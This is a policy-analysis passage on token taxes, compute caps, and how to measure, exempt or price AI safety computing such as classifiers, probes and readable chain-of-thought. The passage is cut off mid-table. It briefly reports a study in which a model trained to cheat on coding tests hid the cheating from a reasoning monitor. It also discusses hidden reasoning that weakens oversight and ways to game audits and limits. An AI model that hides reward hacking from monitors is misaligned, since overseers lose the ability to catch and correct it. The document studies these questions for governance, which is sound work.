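Much written reasoning can be shortened and still lead to the right answer. *ExpThink* (2026) trained a model to reason more briefly, which cut its average number of steps from 218.3 to 80.6 while its accuracy rose from 50.3 to 52.3 percent. "But", "Wait" and other signs of hesitation became 79 percent less common. *Valid ≠ Necessary* (2026) found that about half the steps in human-written solutions could also be compressed, mostly by merging them with others. But both papers judged the shorter text by whether it led to the right answer, and some of the hesitation might have been useful to a monitor, for instance where a model checks whether it has permission.

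Companies can also save tokens without removing any reasoning steps. *Shorthand for Thought* (2026) gives models single tokens, called supertokens, for phrases they often repeat while reasoning. The text stays readable, though the savings are smaller than with methods that cut content. Under a per-token tax, supertokens would let a company lower its bill harmlessly, but they would also be a loophole.

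Shorter reasoning also takes less computing to check. If the reasoning halves in length, a monitor that reads all of it needs about half as much computing, and the company could use the difference to read it twice or run a larger monitor. Length can also cause errors. OpenAI traced two of its monitor's mistakes on Sol to long chains of thought, in which the monitor failed to track whether the user approved the action before or after the model took it.

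Longer reasoning isn't necessarily more honest either. Anwar and colleagues trained a small model to cheat on coding tests and hide it, until a monitor reading its reasoning caught only 1.4 percent of the cheating. Their method raised this to 37.4 percent. When they instead rewarded the model for writing more, the monitor caught only 3.9 percent, although the reasoning was about as long as with their method. What a company trains its model to write therefore matters much more than how many tokens it allows.

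*A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025), which introduced the 0-to-4 ratings, separates them from faithfulness, which is whether the text reflects how the model actually reached its answer. Reasoning can be complete and easy to read but unfaithful. *Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (2026) treats faithfulness and efficiency as independent, so brief reasoning can in principle be faithful. In its experiments, though, training for efficiency cut tokens significantly, while training for faithfulness improved it only modestly. Companies that face a token tax would probably find it easier to shorten the reasoning than to restore any faithfulness lost as a result.

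### How large a tax would have to be

Companies already pay computing costs for every token, so a tax matters only if it adds noticeably to those costs. The earlier model of a company's choices gives a rough estimate of how much reasoning they would cut. With k = 1, the amount of reasoning is inversely proportional to the square root of its price. The table applies this to a large AI model at $15 per million tokens and a small one at $0.50.

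| Levy | Cut in the large model's reasoning | Cut in the small model's reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| 2% of token value | 1% | 1% |
| 50 cents per million tokens | 1.6% | 29% |
| A tenth of a cent per token | 88% | 98% |

A flat tax would have to raise the large model's price by 56 percent, or about $8.40 per million tokens, to cut its reasoning by a fifth. That is nearly 17 times the highest tax Mark Cuban has suggested. For the small model, 28 cents per million tokens would be enough. A flat token tax would therefore shorten the reasoning of cheap models most, including the small, verbose ones that a company might choose because they are easier to monitor. Only a charge as large as a tenth of a cent per token, which is one reading of Steyer's "fraction of a cent", would drastically change the reasoning of expensive models.

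These figures treat the price as the company's cost. If running the large model costs the company $5 per million tokens, a tax of 50 cents raises that cost by 10 percent and cuts the reasoning by about 5 percent. That is still much less than the 63 percent cut in reasoning steps that *ExpThink* achieved for efficiency alone.

The tax would also add little to the existing reasons to hide reasoning. If looping halves the computing and prices follow costs, work that would have used a million tokens at $15 would cost $7.50 less. Avoiding a 50-cent tax altogether would save at most another 50 cents. Kahn mentions that hiding reasoning also has a commercial advantage, because it makes it harder for competitors to train their own models on a company's outputs.

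A hard cap on tokens is more dangerous, because a company that reaches it can't pay for more text. Suppose the cap is 2,000 tokens and a task would benefit from 20,000. With the looped model from the earlier example, a company could fit about 21,000 tokens' worth of computing under the cap, while a company whose model reasoned in plain text would get 2,000. The first company could sell much better answers, but its monitor would have very little reasoning to read. A cap on FLOP would give both companies the same amount of computing, so looping would help only to the extent that it was more efficient.

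## Whether safety computing can be measured separately

A rule that exempts safety computing from a limit, or charges less for it, requires measuring that computing. Companies could measure it fairly well for a classifier that runs as a separate program. When the same computing both improves the answer and makes it safer, the figure depends on how the accountant divides the computing between the two purposes, and two reasonable methods can give results that differ by a factor of three.

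### What companies record now

Ansari rates twenty ways to monitor, verify or control inference by how soon they could be available. The evidence comes mainly from documentation that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Amazon had published by May 2026. These are the ratings that matter most for measuring safety computing:

| What a regulator would get | Readiness |
|---|---|
| Tokens used by each request | Deployable now |
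| Separate counts of reasoning tokens and reused (cached) tokens | Deployable now |
| Evidence from secure hardware that a particular program ran | Near-term, about 2 to 3 years |
| Mathematical proof that a particular model produced an answer | Needs research, about 5 to 10 years |
| Energy used by each request | Speculative |

All four companies already report tokens per request and count reasoning tokens separately. None offers energy per request as a governance measure, although data centers have power meters and chips can report the power they draw. Google's published figure for Gemini shows that a company can estimate energy per request. Ansari thinks European rules on data center energy will soon require such a measure and might move the rating up to near-term.

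None of the token counts that Ansari describes separates safety from other work. Companies also differ in how much of their filtering customers can see. Amazon sells its filter as a paid extra, OpenAI offers a free moderation service that developers call separately, and Anthropic runs its filters on its own servers and tells the developer only that it refused a request. Adding up customers' bills would therefore count Amazon's filtering but miss Anthropic's.

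"Deployable now" means only that a major provider already uses the underlying technology commercially, not that a regulator could trust the results. The ratings are one person's judgment, though a second rater who checked seven of them agreed on five and differed by one level on the other two.

Ansari separately rates each method against twelve kinds of adversary, who differ in their resources and in whether they develop, operate, use or modify the model. Thirteen of the twenty methods are adequate against a user with few resources. None is adequate against an operator with the resources of a state, though three offer partial protection. The operator counts the tokens, so a measure of safety computing has to be adequate against the operator, not the user.

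### A separate classifier

A separate classifier is the easiest check to measure, because it has its own parameters and token count and can run on its own chips. But its overhead depends on the unit used. Suppose a monitor with 10 billion active parameters reads 1,000 tokens written by a model with 100 billion, and tokens cost 50 cents per million for the monitor and $15 per million for the main model. The monitor's overhead is 100 percent in tokens, 10 percent in FLOP and 3.3 percent in money. It is also about 3 percent in electricity, if a given model uses a third as much energy to read a token as to write one. So the token counts that companies already report are the least useful of these figures.

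Dean and Larsen (2026) propose a more suitable record in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*. They want to slow AI development by moving computing away from research that makes models more capable. Each company would log all its computing in GPU-hours, the time its chips spend on each job. The log would list monitoring as its own type of work, and each monitoring entry would identify the jobs being checked.

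In their invented example, a company uses 19 percent of its computing to serve customers and 4 percent to run classifiers that look for misuse. If the classifiers check only customers' requests, the safety overhead is 4 ÷ 19, or 21 percent. In the blog version of the proposal, Larsen and Dean (2026) show the same company after it has cut its capabilities research, with 51 percent going to customers and 11 percent to classifiers. The classifiers' share of all computing has nearly tripled, but the overhead has barely changed, at 22 percent. A regulator looking only at that share would conclude that the company had become much more careful.

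### Computing that does two jobs

Probes, self-critique and readable reasoning all share computing with the answer, so safety's share can't be measured separately. Farmers' accountants have a similar problem with sheep, which produce both wool and meat. They have to choose a rule for how much of the feed to assign to the wool, because no measurement can determine it.

Let J be the computing that the answer and the safety work take together, A what the answer would take alone, and S what it would take to get the same safety alone. Two possible rules are:

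- **Incremental cost:** J − A, which is what the company would save by removing the safety part.
- **Proportional allocation:** J × S ÷ (S + A), which divides the shared computing according to what each purpose would cost alone.

Suppose a model with 100 billion active parameters answers one request by writing 6,000 tokens of reasoning, a 1,000-token draft, and 3,000 tokens of self-critique and revision. If one unit is the computing needed to write 1,000 tokens, or 2 × 10^14 FLOP, the model uses 10 units. A separate classifier a tenth the size reads all 10,000 tokens and uses 1 more unit.

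Counted incrementally, a probe on the main model uses about 0.0001 units. Proportional allocation also requires knowing how much compute the same protection would take without the main model's computation. Cunningham and colleagues' results suggest it would take a separate classifier 2 percent the size of the main model, or 0.2 units here. The safety share is then 10 × 0.2 ÷ 10.2, or about 0.2 units. That is roughly 2,000 times what the probe adds, and almost exactly what the company would have used if it had never switched to a probe.

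Suppose the self-critique would take 2,400 tokens if the model looked only for mistakes and 1,200 if it looked only for harm. Doing both takes 3,000, because the model rewrites the answer only once. The incremental compute for safety is 3 − 2.4 = 0.6 units, and the proportional share is 3 × 1.2 ÷ 3.6 = 1 unit.

But perhaps the company wouldn't have run self-critique just to catch mistakes. Then removing the safety part would save all 3 units. So the incremental computing for safety can depend on a choice the company never had to make, and outsiders have little way of knowing what it would have chosen.

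Readable reasoning is the hardest kind of safety computing to measure separately. If the model needs all 6,000 tokens to solve the problem, and a monitor needs the same 6,000 tokens to see how the model solved it, the incremental computing for safety is zero, but its proportional share is 3 units.

| Part of the request | Computing used | Safety part, by incremental cost | Safety part, by proportional allocation |
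|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifier | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Probe | 0.0001 | 0.0001 | 0.2 |
| Self-critique and revision | 3 | 0.6 | 1 |
| Readable reasoning | 6 | 0 | 3 |
| Draft | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 11 | 1.6 | 5.2 |

Without the safety work, the answer would take 9.4 units. The overhead is therefore 17 percent by incremental cost and 55 percent by proportional allocation, for exactly the same computing. (The second figure counts a little computing twice, because the probe shares tokens with the critique and the reasoning.)

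The incremental figure rises sharply if the company could have used hidden reasoning instead. If looping saved 50 to 90 percent of the computing, as in the studies Kahn described, keeping the reasoning readable would use an extra 3 to 5.4 units, and the total overhead would be between 72 and 175 percent. A company could honestly give any of these figures, depending on what it assumed it would have done otherwise.

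Dean and Larsen do not divide mixed work. They count any computing that makes AI more capable as capabilities work, even if it also makes AI safer. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, also prefer to err in this direction, because they want a definition that still works when companies reframe their work to fit it. Both proposals are mainly about research, but an equally strict rule for inference would count only the classifier and the probe in the example as safety computing, an overhead of 10 percent. Companies would find that figure much harder to inflate, but they would get no credit for the self-critique or for keeping the AI's reasoning readable.

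The extra compute a check uses seems the best guide to whether a limit would squeeze it out, since that is the compute the company would free up by dropping the check. Anthropic has published such figures for its classifiers. They cover checks added to the model, but not any reasoning about safety in the model's own chain of thought.

### Who could check the figures

Irwin and colleagues propose three stages of audit for a token tax, with cloud companies as intermediaries between AI developers and the government.

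1. The cloud company checks the developer's reported tokens against its own logs, without access to the inside of the model.
2. If that fails, the government charges a standard rate based on the average number of tokens that a model of that type uses.
3. If the standard rate doesn't work either, the developer has to give an auditor inside information about how the model produced its output.

Irwin and colleagues concede that only the inside audit would work today, because researchers haven't solved the technical problems in the other two stages. They would put the same duties on the developers that run their own cloud services, but those companies would then be checking themselves.

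A developer that pays tax on tokens has a reason to report too few. It can split the same text into fewer tokens, present an expensive model as a cheap one, or leave out reasoning tokens that the auditor can't see. *Predictive Auditing of Hidden Tokens in LLM APIs via Reasoning Length Estimation* (2025) reproduces a response that used 2,624 reasoning tokens, none of them visible to the customer.

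Most research on token audits deals with the opposite fraud, in which a provider charges customers for tokens it never used. *Invisible Tokens, Visible Bills* (2025) argues that an audit should check whether the number of hidden tokens is plausible and whether they contributed to the answer. *CoIn* (2025) tries to check both. The provider commits to its reasoning tokens in a form it can't change later, and the auditor checks the count and then whether the reasoning is relevant to the answer.

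*Token Inflation* (2026) shows how to beat this check. A provider could reuse or invent plausible reasoning and report, undetected, nearly 16 times as many tokens as it had used. A different auditing method missed an overcount of about 51 percent even though the auditor could see all the reasoning. The underlying problem is that the provider controls the evidence. A company could likewise overstate its safety computing by padding the reasoning with remarks about safety.

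The two kinds of fraud partly cancel out if the tax office can compare a developer's tax return with its customers' bills. At $15 per million tokens and a 2 percent tax, leaving a million tokens off both documents saves 30 cents in tax and loses $15 in sales. The comparison doesn't help with a company's own monitors, because no customer pays for the tokens they use.

The three stages would reveal different things about safety computing. Outside testers can send forbidden requests and see whether the service blocks them, but they can't tell how much computing the check used. A standard figure for safety overhead would be simple, but a company that switched off its monitor would still be credited with the average overhead. With inside access, an auditor could rerun a sample of requests with a classifier or probe switched off and measure the difference in chip time. That wouldn't work for readable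 reasoning, because the auditor would have to compare the model with a second one trained to reason some other way.

The auditor must also check that no computing is missing from the accounts. *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) makes this one of two basic checks, along with confirming that the visible computing follows the claimed split. Otherwise, a company could show the auditor a service with every monitor running while it ran the same model unmonitored on chips the auditor didn't know about.

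Dean and Larsen estimate that stronger auditing could limit errors to about 6 percent, even if companies worked hard to mislead the auditor. If this means 6 percent of all computing, auditors could tell whether capabilities research takes 64 percent of a company's computing or 20 percent, but they couldn't reliably measure a cascade that adds 1 percent.

More precise verification can take more computing than the safety check being verified. Ansari notes that mathematical proofs of inference take far too much computing for commercial use with leading models. *Computational Challenges in Token Economics* (2026) suggests that high-stakes uses can tolerate more verification than fast consumer services, which fits safety computing fairly well. An auditor might closely verify a few agents with access to dangerous tools and only sample ordinary chats.

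### The perplexity proposal

A dispute in late 2026 over a different measure shows how quickly a measure becomes open to gaming once a limit depends on it. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) proposed using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, to compare developers and inform shared safety standards. Under this proposal, developers would agree on limits based on perplexity and other measurements, and wouldn't pass each limit until they could understand and monitor AI well enough.

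A language model gives a probability to every possible next token. If p is the probability it gave to the token that came next, the loss is the average of −ln(p) over a text, and perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss. Lower loss and perplexity mean better predictions. A model that always gave the right token a probability of one half would have a loss of about 0.69 and a perplexity of 2.

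In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) replied for Anthropic that loss is a valuable research tool but has serious drawbacks as the basis for a limit. One is that it is easy to game, since changes to the training setup or test format can move the number. Another is that it ignores reinforcement learning, the later stage of training that teaches models to solve problems and write code. For example, Lorica (2026) reports in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had about the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on an index of capability.

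*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) describes a crude way to cheat. A company could train a very capable model that never writes the letter Z. The model would give every Z a probability of zero, so its loss on any text containing one would be infinite, and it would look far too weak to reach the limit. An auditor would spot that easily, but subtler versions may exist. The paper also says it could be unclear what counts as gaming, for instance if a company changed how it splits text into tokens.

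That change alone can make a big difference. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, with a total loss of 70. If one splits the passage into 100 tokens and the other into 130, their losses per token are 0.70 and 0.54. Davidmanheim (2026) points out in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, so a simple comparison would make Anthropic's models look closer to any limit than they are.

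Safety overhead would be easier to manipulate than perplexity. An auditor can calculate perplexity by applying an agreed formula to a shared text. But when the same computing serves both safety and another purpose, the safety overhead depends on what the company would have done otherwise. A safety exemption would also give companies a reason to exaggerate their safety work, whereas a perplexity limit gives them a reason to make their models look worse.

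Larsen and colleagues support the perplexity limit despite its faults, and expect people to notice the worst gaming and improve the standard. Something similar might happen with separate classifiers, since an auditor would probably notice a monitor that was run ten times on every conversation for no reason. It is much less likely with self-critique, because an auditor can't easily prove that a company has exaggerated how much of it was for safety.

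### Whether to publish safety overhead

Companies could publish their safety overhead even if no exemption or tax depended on it. Some are moving toward this. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* gave a snapshot of how the company allocates its computing and how well it oversees its AI agents. Anthropic plans to let outside evaluators monitor measures like these from inside the company.

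Ranking companies by overhead would reward waste, because a company could raise its rank by running a larger classifier. Anthropic's 2025 classifiers, with 23.7 percent overhead, would rank far above the 2026 version, with about 1 percent, although the newer version seems to work at least as well. Two of the four designs Anthropic compared had the same rate of serious weaknesses, although one used more than five times as much computing as the other.

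A low figure isn't necessarily good news either. A company could cut its published overhead from 23.7 percent to 1 percent by developing a more efficient classifier, or by running the old one on only 4 percent of its conversations.

To tell these apart, readers would need to know what share of traffic each check covers and how often attacks get through. Coverage is probably more useful for catching unannounced cuts. When Anthropic's biological weapons filters were off for 133 million exchanges with contractors, a coverage figure that included contractors would have shown the gap, while the company's average overhead might hardly have changed. Coverage is also simple to count, since a check either ran on a conversation or didn't, and nobody has to decide how to divide shared computing.

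Alongside those two figures, tracking one company's overhead over time becomes informative. If overhead falls by half while coverage and attack results stay the same, the company has probably made its checks more efficient. If overhead and coverage both fall soon after a new limit takes effect, the limit may be squeezing out safety checks. Attackers could use detailed coverage figures to find the products or hours with the weakest checks, so a company might publish only averages and give the details to its auditor.

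## Exempting safety computing, requiring it, or pricing it separately

Suppose an answer needs 100 units of computing and its safety checks need another 24, about the overhead of Anthropic's 2025 classifiers. Suppose also that a law caps the total at 110 units per answer. The company would be 14 units over the cap and would have to cut computing from the answer, the checks or both. Lawmakers who want to protect the checks could exempt them from the cap, require them, or price them separately.

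### One answer under each rule

When all computing counts toward the limit, the company can shorten the answer to 86 units and keep all its checks, or keep the full answer and run only 10 units of checks. A company that can trim both gradually would probably cut some of each. In the earlier model of a company's choices, with the exponents that make checks easier to cut (k = 2 and m = 0.5), the answer shrinks by 10 percent to 90.4 units and the checks by 18 percent to 19.6.

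If the checks are exempt, all 124 units are allowed. The answer could also grow to use 110 units, for a total of 134. That defeats a cap meant to save electricity. It matters much less if the cap is meant to keep models from becoming dangerously capable, because a classifier doesn't make the model more capable.

If the law requires 24 units of checks and counts them toward the 110-unit cap, 86 units remain for the answer, so the customer gets a shorter or worse one.

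A price can't help a company that has reached a hard cap, so suppose the company may go over 110 units if it pays 1 cent for each extra unit. The computing itself also costs 1 cent a unit, and customers will pay enough for the full answer that the company never shortens it. Dropping the checks would cost the company 30 cents in expected lawsuits and lost business. Without any limit, the checks cost 24 cents, so the company runs them. With the charge, the checks put the company 14 units over the limit, which raises their cost to 38 cents, so the company drops them. If the government pays a credit of half a cent for each unit of checks, their cost falls to 26 cents and the company keeps them.

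Now suppose the company relabels 10 units of ordinary reasoning as self-critique. The table also includes a rule that requires a result, such as blocking a certain share of test attacks. We assume that achieving this result takes 24 units of checks.

| Rule | Answer and checks, honestly reported | After relabeling 10 units |
|---|---|---|
| Everything counts | Anything from 86 + 24 to 100 + 10 | No change |
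| Checks exempt | Up to 110 + 24 | Up to 120 + 24 |
| 24 units of checks required | 86 + 24 | 96 + 14 |
| Result required | 86 + 24 | No change |
| Charge with a credit for checks | 100 + 24 | 100 + 24, and the company collects an extra 5 cents |

The exemption fails as a limit because the company can relabel reasoning as safety computing until the cap no longer restrains the answer. The required amount fails more dangerously, because the company cuts its real checks by 42 percent while reporting full compliance. The credit wastes public money, but the company still has the same reason to run real checks, since it can collect the 5 cents with or without them.

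Lawmakers could limit the exemption to 24 units. A company that wanted a longer answer could then relabel some of its reasoning as safety checks, which would leave less of the exemption for real checks. It could, for example, run 120 units of answer and 14 of checks.

### How pollution rules treat control equipment

Governments have long given special treatment to equipment that protects the public without improving the product. Section 169 of the *Internal Revenue Code*, which Congress added in 1969, lets a company deduct the cost of a certified pollution-control facility over 60 months. Suppose a scrubber costs $15 million and the company would otherwise deduct $1 million a year for 15 years. Under section 169, it deducts $3 million a year for five years. At a 21 percent tax rate, it pays $420,000 less tax in each of the first five years and $210,000 more in each of the next ten. The total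 tax is the same, so the Commonwealth of Massachusetts describes the benefit as a deferral of tax or an interest-free loan.

The law has several protections against relabeling, and most of them have a plausible counterpart for AI:

| Condition in section 169 | How it might apply to an AI service |
|---|---|
| The equipment must be identifiable as a treatment facility | A separate classifier qualifies, but self-critique inside a chain of thought doesn't |
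| State and federal agencies must both certify it | An outside tester approves each check |
| It must not significantly raise output, cut operating costs or change the production process | A classifier for weapons requests qualifies, but a critique that also improves the answer doesn't |
| It doesn't qualify to the extent that profits from running it will recover its cost | The check in Claude Code's auto mode might not qualify, because customers value the convenience |

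Congress added the condition on output and costs in 1976. Federal rules reproduced by CustomsMobile define a significant change as more than 5 percent. An AI regulator could apply the same threshold by switching off a supposed safety check on a sample of requests. If the answers got more than 5 percent worse, the check would not qualify, because it would be contributing too much to the quality of the answers.

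This test would catch a company that relabeled essential reasoning, but a company could pass by relabeling the 10 units that contribute least. *ExpThink* showed that a model can lose much of its reasoning without becoming less accurate, so a company may have plenty of reasoning to relabel this way.

Emissions limits offer another precedent. *Output-Based Regulations* (2015), a handbook from the U.S. Environmental Protection Agency, explains that a limit on pollution per megawatt-hour can use gross or net output. Gross output is everything the generator produces. Net output subtracts the electricity the plant itself uses, including for pollution controls. Suppose a plant generates 100 megawatt-hours, uses 5 of them to run a scrubber and emits 95 pounds of a pollutant. It emits 0.95 pounds per gross megawatt-hour and 1 pound per net megawatt-hour.

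A limit based on gross output works like an exemption for the scrubber's electricity. A limit based on net output gives the plant a reason to find a more efficient scrubber, but the operator may have to account separately for every device that uses power. EPA lists federal limits based on gross output for combustion turbines and industrial boilers, and limits based on both for electric utility steam units. Lawmakers would face the same choice with AI, because exempting safety checks removes some of the pressure to make them efficient, while counting them creates a reason to drop them.

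An agency might not be free to add an exemption that Congress left out of a law. In 2002, EPA exempted certain pollution-control projects from its permit program for new and modified plants, even if they increased some pollutants while reducing others. A federal appeals court rejected the exemption in 2005, writing, "The statute authorizes no such exception" (ruling reproduced by FindLaw). A classifier that reduces misuse but uses more electricity involves a similar tradeoff. If Congress wants an energy law to exempt such a classifier, it should probably write the exemption into the law.

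### How much companies relabel

The best estimate of relabeling comes from *Notching R&D Investment with Corporate Income Tax Cuts in China* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2021), which studies a Chinese tax break called InnoCom. The program cuts a company's income tax rate to 15 percent if the company spends enough of its revenue on research and development. The normal rate was 33 percent for domestic companies before 2008 and 25 percent afterward. Since 2008, the spending threshold has been 3, 4 or 6 percent of revenue, depending on the company's size.

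A threshold like this strongly tempts companies just below it to reach it. Suppose a medium-sized company has revenue of 100 million yuan and profits of 10 million, and spends 3.9 percent of its revenue on research. Spending another 100,000 yuan on research would bring it to the 4 percent threshold and save it 1 million yuan in tax.

Many companies reported spending just enough to qualify. Some of the increase was real, but Chinese accounting rules place research within administrative expenses, so a company could move other office costs onto the research line. Chen and colleagues found that other administrative expenses dropped sharply at the thresholds, as relabeling would cause them to. They fitted a model of companies' choices to the data and estimated that 24.2 percent of reported research spending was relabeled.

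In the AI example, the company relabels 10 of the 34 units it reports as checks, or 29 percent, which is fairly close to what real companies have done. The Chinese program still achieved something, since about three quarters of the reported spending was genuine.

Relabeling may be easier with computing than with research spending. Chinese companies couldn't easily invent research expenses, because the tax authorities had invoices from their suppliers. A company that runs self-critique on its own chips has no such invoice. Self-critique is also harder to separate from reasoning than research is from office costs, and even an honest company might not know how to classify some of its computing.

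However, there are far fewer leading AI companies than Chinese manufacturers, so auditors could examine each one closely. Chen and colleagues found that when relabeling is common, a threshold can work better than a credit for every yuan spent, because the authorities can make cheating harder by concentrating on the companies that claim to have passed the threshold. An AI law could similarly raise a company's cap from 110 to 124 units if an audit found that its checks covered all traffic and stopped enough attacks. The company would have no reason to improve its checks beyond that point, but it also couldn't gain by relabeling a few more units.

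### Legal duties in Europe and California

The European Union already requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to do safety work, though it does not set an amount of computing for it. The European Commission says that the safety and security part of its code of practice is relevant only to the small number of companies whose models pose systemic risk under the AI Act. The code is voluntary, but it helps companies meet mandatory duties in the Act. *EU publishes General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Hill, 2025) reports that those duties took effect in August 2025. The EU's AI Office can enforce them for new models from August 2026 and for older models from August 2027.

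Companies that sign the Code of Practice must decide whether a model's systemic risks are acceptable before they go ahead with it. If the risks are not acceptable, the company must first reduce them to an acceptable level, according to an analysis by ALLAI (2025), a Dutch organization that works on responsible AI. The measures listed in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* include filtering, continuous monitoring and training models to refuse. The *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) adds that companies will often have to use at least the state of the art, unless a less advanced method can conclusively rule out the risk. Signatories also recognize the importance of continuously assessing whether their safeguards work.

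California's SB 53, enacted in 2025, requires large developers of the most advanced models to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and follow it, but sets no standard for how safe a model must be. If a developer's plan promises to screen every conversation about biology, screening only half of them to stay under a computing limit would break the law. The developer could change the plan, but it would have to publish the new version and explain the change within 30 days. If the plan was specific enough, this would expose some of the cuts that outsiders would otherwise miss. The fine is at most $1 million per violation, which may be less than a large company would save by cutting the checks.

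A rule that requires a safety result avoids the need to count safety computing. The regulator can send test attacks and see how many get through, whatever the company calls its computing. The company can also choose the most efficient way to pass. EPA gives a similar example for power plants with a limit of 1.3 pounds of nitrogen oxides per megawatt-hour. A plant that is 34 percent efficient needs equipment that removes 60 percent of the pollution, while one that is 44 percent efficient needs to remove only 48 percent.

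An AI company might instead use a cascade like Anthropic's, which adds about 1 unit rather than 24. The full answer and its checks would then take about 101 units and fit under the cap. A law requiring 24 units of checks would still leave only 86 units for the answer, even if the cascade made most of that computing unnecessary.

Outcome duties also have weaknesses. Test attacks may not resemble the ones real attackers find. Under the EU code, the company is the first to judge which risks are acceptable. Both laws focus on very large harms, so they may do little to protect checks for users in distress.

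A duty to run safety checks can also conflict with a cap. Suppose a few dangerous tasks are safe only with the hundredfold computing described earlier, and the cap allows only twice the computing of an ordinary answer. The company can then obey both laws only by no longer offering those tasks. Lawmakers might be happy with that result, but they should choose it deliberately.

### Separate prices for energy and harm

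Jan Tinbergen, a Dutch economist, argued that a government generally needs at least as many policy instruments as it has independent goals. Energy use and misuse are different side effects of AI, so a single tax on computing can't be right for both. An answer that helps someone make a weapon can use far less electricity than a harmless one.

Suppose each unit of computing costs 1 cent and does another 0.1 cents of environmental damage. Our 24 units of checks prevent 40 cents of expected harm, of which the company would bear only 20 cents. The checks cost society 26.4 cents, including the environmental damage, so they are worth running.

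- **With an energy tax of 0.1 cents per unit**, the checks cost the company 26.4 cents and save it 20, so it drops them.
- **If the checks are exempt from the tax**, they cost 24 cents and still save only 20, so the company drops them anyway.
- **With the energy tax on everything and a separate charge for the other 20 cents of harm**, the checks cost 26.4 cents and save 40, so the company keeps them.

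The exemption fails because the energy tax was never the main reason to drop the checks. The separate charge addresses the actual problem, and the tax still gives the company a reason to find checks that use less electricity.

Charging for harm is difficult because nobody can measure it for each answer. Courts can make companies pay after an accident, subject to the limits discussed earlier. A regulator could also charge a fee based on the share of test attacks that get through. Bornstein and Bedi mention a deposit that a company would get back with interest if its model caused no safety problems within a set time. If better checks cut the chance of losing a $1 billion deposit from 5 percent to 1 percent, they are worth $40 million to the company, before interest. The company would lose nothing, though, if investigators failed to trace the harm to its model.

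### Why public-finance economists would not tax monitors

In 1971, the economists Peter Diamond and James Mirrlees showed that, under certain conditions, a government whose taxes are meant to raise money rather than reduce harm should tax what people consume but not the inputs to production. The main conditions are that the government can tax final goods freely and that companies don't keep untaxed pure profits.

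For example, suppose a company can check a batch of answers equally well with a monitor for $24 or with human reviewers for $25. A 10 percent token tax raises the monitor's cost to $26.40, so the company switches to the reviewers. The check now costs society $1 more, and the government collects no tax from the monitor. A tax on the finished service could raise the same money without changing how the company checks its answers.

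Korinek and Lockwood (2026) apply this result to AI in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*. They would tax tokens only in final consumption, through a value-added tax with exemptions for businesses, as long as people remain the main consumers of what the economy produces. This reasoning underlies the distinction between consumer and business use in their shorter article, *The future of tax policy* (2026). By contrast, AI companies and business users would pay the token tax that Ramzanali lists, and Ramzanali lists a value-added tax as a separate option.

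Under a value-added tax, each company charges tax on its sales and subtracts the tax it has paid to its suppliers. Suppose the rate is 10 percent, and an AI company buys monitoring for $24 and sells the checked answers to consumers for $200:

1. The monitoring supplier charges $2.40 in tax and sends it to the government.
2. The AI company charges its customers $20 in tax, subtracts the $2.40 it paid the supplier and sends the government $17.60.
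3. The government receives $20 in total, which is 10 percent of what consumers spent before tax.

If the company builds its own monitor, the government still receives $20. A simple 10 percent tax on every sale would collect $22.40 when the company buys monitoring and $20 when it builds its own, which would discourage companies from hiring outside specialists. If the customer is a business, it subtracts the $20 from the tax it owes on its own sales, and its customers pay tax on the final product.

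This design also makes relabeling pointless, because the tax depends on the price of the service. Nobody has to decide whether 10 units were reasoning or self-critique. But companies and consumers could exploit the distinction between business and personal use, for example by buying a chatbot subscription for personal use through a business account.

Korinek and Lockwood discuss taxes that raise revenue and explicitly leave aside taxes that correct social harms. A kilowatt-hour causes the same pollution whether it runs a chatbot or a monitor, so their argument gives no reason to exempt monitors from a tax meant to reduce pollution. They also discuss research by Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz, who find that taxing technology that replaces workers can be worthwhile when other ways to help those workers are costly. A token tax meant to protect jobs might therefore deliberately cover monitors that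 replace human reviewers.

Leaving monitors untaxed also doesn't give anyone a reason to run them. The company that saves only 20 cents by running 24 cents' worth of checks would still drop them.

### A safety adjustment to tradable allowances

Bornstein and Bedi's system of yearly allowances could reward safety through its existing assistance factor, one of the three numbers that set a company's free allowances. The factor can go above 1 to reward clean energy, or below 1 to penalize fossil fuels, monopolistic behavior or a violation in the previous year. A regulator could also raise it for companies whose safety checks pass an outside test.

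In the earlier example, a monitor doubled the number of allowances a company had to buy, and a higher benchmark didn't reduce the incentive to switch it off. The assistance factor can do so, because it can depend on the checks. Suppose it is 0.9 normally and 1.0 for a company that passes the test:

| Company's choice | Computing (10^23 FLOP) | Free allowances (10^23 FLOP) | Allowances it must buy (10^23 FLOP) |
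|---|---|---|---|
| No checks | 8.00 | 7.20 | 0.80 |
| Monitor that adds 10 percent | 8.80 | 8.00 | 0.80 |
| Cascade that adds 1 percent | 8.08 | 8.00 | 0.08 |

The company now buys the same number of allowances with the 10 percent monitor as with no checks. If a cascade can pass the same test, the company keeps the savings, so it still has a reason to be efficient. Relabeling reasoning as self-critique doesn't change how many allowances the company needs, because the factor depends on the test result.

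The increase in the factor exactly cancels a check's cost in allowances if it equals the computing the check uses per answer divided by the benchmark. Here that is (0.8 × 10^14) ÷ (8 × 10^14), or 0.1. For our 24 units of checks and a benchmark of 100 units, it would be 0.24. The company would still pay for the chips and electricity the check uses.

If the total is fixed, giving some companies extra allowances leaves fewer for others. If every company passed the test, the regulator would have to lower the benchmark, and each might end up with about as many allowances as before. But a company that stopped passing would still lose allowances, so the incentive to pass would remain. EPA describes a similar arrangement for power plants, in which states give emission allowances to renewable generators. Total emissions stay the same, but the arrangement encourages more renewable energy if states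 regularly update the allocation.

Bornstein and Bedi's scheme would cover only inference for consumer use, so it might not apply to an AI agent working on its developer's own systems. In that case, the factor would do nothing to encourage checks on the agent.

### Which remedy suits which limit

The best remedy depends on the purpose of the limit as well as on what it counts:

| Limit | Most suitable remedy | Main reason |
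|---|---|---|
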